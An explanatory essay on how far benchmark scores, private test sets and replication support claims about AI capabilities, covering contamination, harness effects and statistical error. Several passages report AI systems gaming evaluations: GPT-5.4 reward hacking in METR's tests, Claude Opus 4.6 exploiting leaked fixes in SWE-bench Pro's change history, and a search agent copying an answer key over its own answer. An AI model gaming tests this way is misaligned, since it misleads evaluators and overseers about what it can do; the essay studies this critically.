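# Private test sets and independent replication as evidence for claims about what AI systems can do

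## What a capability claim says and what a test score can show

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a stated kind of task, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. Developers publish such claims with each new system, and buyers, investors and governments act on them. The evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score can mislead if the system was trained on the tasks, if the answer key contains mistakes, or if the developer ran the test twenty times and published only the best run. To guard against such problems, researchers mainly use private test sets, whose tasks are hidden from the public and the developers, and replication, which means testing the claim again with new tasks, new software or a new team.

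### Models and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a developer has adjusted by training on data. By itself it cannot open a file, run code or recall what it did an hour ago. Other software, which evaluators call the harness, sends it instructions, runs tools for it, stores its notes, retries failed steps and determines when to stop. Most outside evaluators have no copy of the model and use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own program send text over the internet to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns evaluators that two providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because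 one of them lets it take in less text at a time.

Memory explains much of why one model gets different scores in different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing, without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the poor results of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

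### A claim written out in full

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is a set of 43 very hard mathematics problems, 41 of them private, and the research group publishes its test settings in unusual detail. The model may reason at length and run Python code. It has a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, and it scores one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. With those settings, a complete claim about an invented Model M might run as follows:

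> Model M correctly answers 80% of research-level mathematics problems like those in FrontierMath Tier 4, with one attempt and at most 1,000,000 tokens for each. Model M here means the version that its maker served through its API on 1 October 2026, run at its highest reasoning setting in Epoch AI's harness with a Python tool.

That sentence specifies the system and version, the harness, the budget, the kind of task and the success rate. Launch announcements are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced the model of that name, says "Astra saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score." (A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from each other.) The sentence gives the system, the test and a rounded rate, but not the harness, the budget, the number of attempts or the number of problems. A note below the page's tables adds that the scores are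 the maximum at any effort setting, and that OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through the API, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* makes a broader claim with "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences", which covers two whole fields and gives no rate, though a table of scores follows.

### Once, or at a rate

Some claims are about a single feat. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. Mathematicians can check a proof without running the model, so the proof is strong evidence that the feat happened. But it doesn't give a success rate, because we don't know how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. The word "helped" also leaves unclear how much people contributed. A model can achieve a difficult feat and still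 have a low success rate on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of software does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four attempts, so most of its failures must be on tasks it fails repeatedly. The four-attempt figure is useful to someone who can easily check each answer and try again, but someone who can't recognise a wrong answer needs the single-attempt figure.

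The most lenient measure is the share of tasks that any system has ever solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers an earlier 48-problem version of the test that has since been corrected, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that solved six problems each and eight different problems between them. All models combined had solved nine problems across all runs, or 19%, and no system had come near that in a single run.

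### Best performance and fair comparison

Rates also serve different purposes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, distinguishes three kinds of claim and matches a harness to each.

A claim of capability under strong elicitation is about the best a system can do. Elicitation means drawing out that performance. The evaluator should use the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably choose, and report the tools, budget and cost. The result is often a lower bound on what the system can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

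A controlled comparison tests the claim that one system outperforms another. The evaluator holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one shared harness or a small set chosen beforehand. The playbook's remaining kind of claim, safeguard robustness, is that a system's protections withstand misuse. To test it, the evaluator has to mount the strongest attack the relevant adversary could manage, including any custom harness.

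The scheme is sound, but it also benefits OpenAI, which asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own coding product. OpenAI's models do better in harnesses built for them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, now publishes scores from the standard harness and an adapted one side by side. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's features. Launch tables tend to mix the two purposes. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored without the adapted harness, with a footnote about Astra's setup. Anthropic's table has a row for a cybersecurity test on which, according to its own footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. A reader would mistake either row for a controlled comparison.

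### Six premises

To get from "the system scored 80% on this test" to "the system can do this kind of work about 80% of the time", or from a higher score to a better system, one has to accept six things:

1. The tasks were new to the system.
2. The tasks and the answer keys are correct.
3. The tasks represent the ability that the claim names.
4. The tested system and settings are those that the claim names.
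5. Nobody picked the result from among many.
6. The difference exceeds chance.

Contamination occurs when a system is exposed to the tasks or answers in training or comes across them during the test. This breaks premise 1 and inflates the score. Faulty tasks break premise 2 and lower the score more often than they raise it. They are common even in carefully made tests. For example, Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

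The broadest claims fail at premise 3. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends checking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which it cannot (such as intelligence). Accurate arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it is very little evidence that the model is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, whose results companies often cite as proof of general reasoning ability.

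Schools infer broad ability from narrow exams, and they can draw on long experience of how people who pass go on to perform. Nobody has that experience with a new model yet, and benchmark makers seldom offer other evidence in its place. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measure, or no definition. A little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measure what they are meant to.

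A system can also break premise 3 on a well-chosen task by reward hacking, which means scoring through a shortcut that the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI's playbook gives the example of GPT-5.4. The evaluation group METR tested how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from shortcuts.

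The problem with premise 4 is mostly missing information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of those settings and the developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so there was no second report to compare. Test makers do not disclose much more. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined eight papers that introduce benchmarks for agents (systems that work through many steps with tools). None specified its harness completely, and none gave the cost of running the models.

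Premise 5 matters more on some tests than on others. OpenAI reports the highest score across effort settings, but in ARC Prize's runs with the adapted harness all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so choosing the best one added little. Suppose instead a developer tries ten equally good versions of a system, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each on a fresh set of 43 tasks. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about nine points too high. A less obvious form of selection occurs when evaluators adjust their prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to set aside separate tasks that they do not look at until they finish tuning.

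### How much is chance

Premise 6 has a formula. Suppose that a system would succeed at a share *p* of all tasks of some kind, and that an evaluator draws *n* of them at random. The score will land near *p*, and the standard error measures how near. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

with the observed score standing in for the unknown *p*. For a score of 80% on 43 tasks this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 43) = 0.061, or about 6 points. On 500 tasks, the size of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it is about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the 43-task score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 92%, and the 500-task score with one from 76.5% to 83.5%. To halve the error one needs four times as many tasks.

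Comparisons between systems are noisier than single scores because both scores carry error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For two systems near 80% on 43 tasks, it is 8.6 points, so a gap has to reach about 17 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On 500 tasks, the gap has to reach about 5 points. When both systems have taken the same test, Miller recommends comparing them task by task, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the gap needed on 43 tasks falls to 12 points. Related questions increase the gap needed. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

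According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the work covered in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of many models and found that a third of the score gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant.

The formula is less reliable on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the true rate may be below 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older method that is more accurate with few questions.

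OpenAI's table gives Astra's FrontierMath score as 97.6%, which fits 40 right answers out of the 41 private problems. The simple formula gives a 95% confidence interval that runs past 100%, while Wilson's runs from 87% to 99.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% in the same table, which fits 36 out of 41, so Astra leads by four problems, or about 1.7 standard errors if one treats the two results as separate samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. Astra's lead shows that it did better on these 41 problems, but is weak evidence that it would do better on another 41 like them.

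## How scores on public tests become inflated

Most benchmarks are public. Their makers put the questions online, usually with the answers, so that anyone can run the test and check the marking. Developers train their models on text from the web, so a model's training data may include a test's questions. If it does, the first premise, that the tasks were new to the system, is false.

A single question is enough to show how this happens. GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). A model can have an advantage on this problem in four ways:

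1. Its training data contains an exact copy of the problem, perhaps with the solution.
2. Its training data contains a paraphrase, such as a problem about Anna, who posts three-page letters to two cousins every Monday and Thursday. Researchers call this a semantic duplicate, because anyone who can solve it can solve the original.
3. It can browse the web during the test, and it finds a page that gives the answer.
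4. Its training data contains thousands of other arithmetic word problems that merely resemble this one.

A test is contaminated if the model trained on exact copies or paraphrases of its questions, or found the answers by browsing. Training on similar problems is more like studying for an exam, and whether it inflates the score depends on the claim the score is used to support. Practising thousands of word problems makes a model better at them, but its score is then poor evidence of general mathematical ability.

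### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, was for a time the standard measure of how well models write code. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that pairs resolved issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that resolved them. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two sets of tests, which the model never sees, then run on the result. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Many of the original tasks were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers per task, and kept 500.

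The projects, their fixes and their release notes are all public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines the consequences. The company became suspicious when its own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the website-building toolkit Django, require a new parameter named `edit_only`. The task description doesn't ask for this parameter, so a programmer working from the description would have had to guess it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that `edit_only` was added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code in the task might be older. The model had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes.

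To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three companies about every task in the set. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get details from the model it was questioning, adjusting its approach based on what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task that model had revealed. For the cases rated strongest, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples the company published.

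| Model questioned | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | Task ID and part of the description | The method that the fix changed, and the exact condition that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and the subject of the issue | The file and method, the four lines of code that the fix removed, and the programmer's comment above them, word for word |
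| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Task ID only | Details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers |

All three models had therefore seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions in training. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't calculate from the audit how many points memorization added. They also can't use the examples to rank the models by contamination, because OpenAI acknowledges that the models probably differ in general capability.

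It is also unclear where the models learned the fixes. A developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on the answers, because each fix is in every later version of the project's code. To remove the answers, the developer would have to leave out Django and the other projects in the benchmark, which a good coding model should be trained on.

The audit's other main finding was faulty tasks, which usually lower scores. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix fails if it uses another name.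 In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description left out. One such task came from a code change that resolved three issues, but its description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. Near that ceiling, flawed tasks and memorization compound each other, because when a description omits something the tests require, a model that remembers the fix can pass, while a model that programs better but doesn't remember it will fail. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, because they had the missing information.

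OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Questioning models in the same way about SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### How much exposure raises a score

A test question can appear in a model's training data without improving the model's score. To measure any improvement, researchers train models that differ only in whether, or how often, their training data includes the test.

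In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The gains vanished completely when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised the solutions as strings of text and learned no mathematics from them.

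The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than commercial models have, and without contamination it could solve almost nothing in MATH. So the experiment can't show how memory and real ability combine in a large model. It also doesn't establish a safe number of copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies but lost the advantage sooner when training continued on fresh text.

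Far fewer copies of a test are enough to inflate scores late in training. After the first, very long stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it for a shorter time on selected examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. One version was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks. Another was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 40.0%, compared with 21.7% for the clean version, while the two versions scored the same on another competition, the 2023 AMC. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated version still scored higher on two of the six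 benchmarks.

In both experiments a model could also, in principle, solve a problem without having seen the answer. Singh (2026) removed that possibility in *LeakScale* by writing 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to choose from. A private list determined which value was right, and nothing in the task indicated it, so a model that hadn't seen the list could only guess and would be right 25% of the time. Singh then trained two versions of each model. One saw the list for half of the tasks and the other saw it for the other half, with every entry repeated 32 times, so for each task he could compare a version that had seen the answer with one that hadn't.

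Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. On database queries, Google's Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 points and the smaller Mistral 7B gained 3.2. On Python tasks, Mistral gained 7.2 points and Gemma gained 4.3. Because the gains vary this much, there is no standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score.

Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gains, which ranged from 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also changed the structure of the tasks, the gains were still between 2.8 and 5.6 points. Schaeffer and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result, but their models had to recall long MATH solutions, and a small change to the question disrupts that recall. Singh's models had to recall only which value went with which key, and the key was still there after the rewording. Evaluators sometimes reword a test to check for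 contamination. A large drop in the score is a warning sign, but a model can also keep its score because it has memorized the answer.

### Paraphrases

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by looking for shared text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, for instance, looked for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test, but a filter like that misses paraphrased questions.

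Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check how many paraphrased test problems the filters miss. Olmo 3's training data is public, and for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first stage. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test taken from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The most effective standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they found for CodeForces, and no standard filter would have removed even 1% of those for MBPP. One of Olmo's training sets also contained exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test, a mistake that the Olmo team has since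 fixed.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and thousands of people have written such a function for their own purposes. A model that learned to do this from ordinary code has learned some programming, which is hard to call cheating.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a test of reasoning about short mystery stories. They split its 250 problems in half and wrote four paraphrases of each problem in one half. They then put these 500 paraphrases into a set of 10,000 training examples, so that each problem's paraphrases made up about the same share of the set as they had estimated for duplicates of a typical MBPP exercise in Olmo's data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher on the paraphrased problems, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other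 half, than the same models trained on clean data.

A paraphrase of one question can raise the score on other questions in the same test, so deleting the contaminated questions from the results wouldn't undo the inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization when the gain doesn't extend to related tests. Their evidence that it doesn't extend is weak, because Olmo scored close to chance on the related mystery test both before and after. The gains should also be read with caution, because paraphrases made up 5% of the training mixture, which is a lot for a single benchmark, and part of Olmo's gap with the clean model came from the clean model getting worse during training. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped, and one kind lowered scores by more than 8 points. On MBPP they helped, but they also raised the score on a separate programming test, HumanEval, from 55%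 to 67%, which suggests that the model had learned something useful.

Some researchers try to repair a contaminated score by changing how the model generates text, so that it can't simply recite memorized answers. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure of success for these methods, which compares the treated model's average score with that of a clean model, is misleading. If the treatment leaves scores on half of the questions 20 points too high and pushes scores on the other half 20 points too low, the averages match even though no question's score has been corrected. When Hou and colleagues compared the models question by question, they found that earlier methods worked much less well than their inventors had reported. They propose a better method, but checking any method this way requires a clean version of the same model, which an outside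 evaluator of a commercial system doesn't have.

### Answers found during the test

Many systems now search the web while they work, so they can find a test's answers even if their training data didn't contain them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. When the agents took Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, their searches turned up a copy of the test for about 3% of the questions. The copy was on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy, and gave the copy's answer instead.

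When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this changes the score on the whole exam by about half a point at most. The true effect may be larger, because other sites also carry test questions. Scores also fell when the researchers limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, but this limit may have excluded legitimate information too. However, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face.

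Questions and answers from older tests leak more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that only point to a copy of the test, pages that contain the question or its source without the answer, and pages that contain both. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions copied on many websites, the agent found the answer for about a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test.

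Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4 percentage points, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent they tested scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where no search result had pointed to a copy of a test. I would be cautious about this estimate.

The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying can explain at most 2 of the 4 points. The rest may come from other clues on the pages, or from one group of questions being easier than the other. On two of the other medical tests, the agent did worse on the questions whose search results pointed to a copy.

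### Practice on similar material

Training on material that only resembles a test has less predictable effects. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo on the texts in its data that were most similar to the test questions but did not duplicate them. The MuSR score barely changed, the MBPP score rose by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, and the ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Sharing a topic with the test questions was not enough to help, but paraphrases of other questions from the same test did help on MuSR, probably because they have the same structure as the questions used for scoring.

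A model's general knowledge can also make a test easier than its designers intended. BrowseComp measures how well an agent finds obscure facts on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the search tools from eleven models. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory. It may have seen the questions or simply learned the facts, but in either case much of its BrowseComp score is not evidence that it can search.

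### Rebuilding the test

Researchers can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall, instead of looking for contamination in the training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The new set, GSM1k, matched the old one in the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers.

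Scores would have fallen even without contamination if the new problems had been harder, so the researchers checked for this. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's release, which can't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

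Among the models of 2024, those with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. For a model scoring near 80%, that is about five standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Scores dropped consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's, but little or not at all for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But the correlation was moderate, so memorisation is unlikely to be the only cause.

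Even the models whose scores dropped could do arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models were good enough not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

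An earlier rebuilt test shows why the checks on difficulty matter. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to build a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the same instructions to workers on the same platform. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller image test. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

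Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. Let *A* be a model's score on a test and *P* its accuracy over all the images that the same recipe could have produced. Then

*A*(old) − *A*(new) = [*A*(old) − *P*(old)] + [*P*(old) − *P*(new)] + [*P*(new) − *A*(new)].

The drop in scores from the old test to the new one has three parts. The first is inflation from years of tuning models on the same test images, the second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and the third is chance, which is about 1 point either way with 10,000 images. Separating the first part from the second requires comparing many models. Newer models dropped less than older ones, although they came after more rounds of tuning and should have dropped more if tuning were the cause. On ImageNet the new score was roughly 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on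 the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest of their new images, the scores almost exactly matched the old ones. They concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the originals, even though they had tried to copy the original process in every detail.

### When rankings survive

The order of the models hardly changed on the new ImageNet test. The model ranked first on the original test fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first, but their new scores differed by no more than a tenth of a point. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both tests.

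Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues that rankings carry over from one test to another but absolute scores do not. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he gives the example of ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt thinks this consistency in rankings is the main reason public tests have been useful at all.

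If Hardt is right, a public test can support the claim that one system is better than another at a kind of task, or that a new method improves on an old one, but not a claim about how often a system succeeds. Readers can't work out from a model's rank whether it will label 83% or 72% of photographs correctly. Claims that a model has reached human level have the same problem, because they compare the model's absolute score with a person's.

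Rankings held up in the ImageNet era partly because the models had all trained on the same images. Language models train on different data, most of it secret, and Hardt warns that this threatens their rankings. Suppose one model can solve 80% of new problems and another 76%. If contamination adds 8 points to the second model's score alone, the worse model leads by 4 points. GSM1k showed that inflation can differ this much between developers. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems. In rankings that combine many tests, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

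Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material just before the test. This would make the comparison fairer, but the evaluator would need permission and the means to fine-tune every model, and the models tested would no longer be the ones people use.

Even with equal preparation, a ranking is only useful where the gaps between scores are large enough. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that adjacent systems in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. Being one place above a rival in that top ten is therefore not good evidence that a system is better.

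## What a hidden test set adds

The obvious protection against contamination is a hidden test set. The evaluator keeps the tasks secret, runs each system on them and publishes only the score. The argument for trusting such a score has four steps:

1. The tasks are secret, so the system did not train on them.
2. A system that did not train on a task cannot have memorised its answer.
3. A system that gives the right answer without having memorised it has worked the answer out.
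4. A system that works out the answers to these tasks can do the same for the whole kind of task they stand for.

If all four steps hold, a high score shows a general ability. Any of them can fail.

### Secret tasks with public answers

Step 1 can fail because a secret task may have a public answer. Scale AI divided the 1,865 software tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) into three subsets. The public subset has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, the held-out subset has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, and the commercial subset has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups. Scale keeps the held-out and commercial tasks secret.

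But anyone can download the 12 projects behind the held-out subset, with the fixes already in the code. Only the choice of tasks and the wording of the descriptions are secret. Deng and colleagues expect the projects' licences to deter AI companies from training on the code. Licences such as the GPL oblige anyone who distributes software built from the code to publish their own source code on the same terms. The licences make such training legally risky, but the code is still on the web. Step 1 is much safer for the commercial subset, because outsiders never had access to that code.

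A system can also find the answer inside the test. Morph (2026), a company that sells access to coding models, reports that the software environments in which agents work on SWE-bench Pro contained each project's full history of changes, including the fix that the agent had to write. A user ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 of the tasks, in a harness called mini-swe-agent, and reported that the model exploited this history in 21% of them. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week. Keeping the tasks private would not have prevented the problem, since the agent needed no earlier knowledge of them.

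Step 2 fails if someone else has independently written the same task, as programmers have for many of the short exercises in MBPP, so the tasks must be original as well as secret.

When the questions in a hidden test set are original, a model can score much lower on them than on public questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but only a very large difference in difficulty would produce that result without memorisation.

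Step 3 doesn't account for guessing and shortcuts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guesses at random scores 25% on average. Reward hacking also works on secret tasks, because an agent can discover during the test that the marking software accepts an incomplete solution.

### New wording, familiar type

Suppose an evaluator secretly writes 500 arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8k. In one of them, Priya sends a four-page report to three clients twice a month, and the solver must work out how many pages she sends in a year (288). No model has seen this problem. But a model trained on thousands of similar ones may have learned to multiply all the numbers and convert the result to a year, which gives the right answer here. The same model might fail if the problem added that one of the clients cancelled in June.

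In this case the model worked the problem out and had not memorised the answer, so only step 4 is in doubt. Such a routine supports the claim that the model "solves ordinary school arithmetic problems", but not the claim that it "reasons about unfamiliar problems".

Training on problems similar to those in a hidden test can raise scores on it substantially. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of half of the MuSR mystery problems, and scores on the other half, which was in effect a hidden test, rose by 10 to 11 points. When a benchmark's public and hidden parts come from the same source, developers can produce this effect on purpose by writing thousands of tasks that resemble the public ones and training on them. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that software tasks like those in SWE-bench are useful for training models as well as testing them.

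Keeping the test tasks secret still changes what a developer can aim at. Truong and colleagues argue this using economic models in which one party sets the rewards and the other decides where to put its effort. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting several measures of performance, so the worker has to spread effort over all the measures. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know which tasks will count has to prepare for every task of the type being tested. The model's result depends on assumptions, including that the worker dislikes risk, and secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training narrowly on that type of task.

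A score on a hidden test set supports the claim that a system does about as well on new tasks from the same source. Scores on public test sets often can't support this claim. Claims about other kinds of tasks need further evidence, because hiding the test set doesn't show how well the system does on them.

### How random guessers can beat chance

Every score an evaluator reports reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who tests many versions of a system and chooses among them by their scores on the hidden test is using that information, and the chosen version's score will be too high. This overfitting by reuse can happen even if no task leaks.

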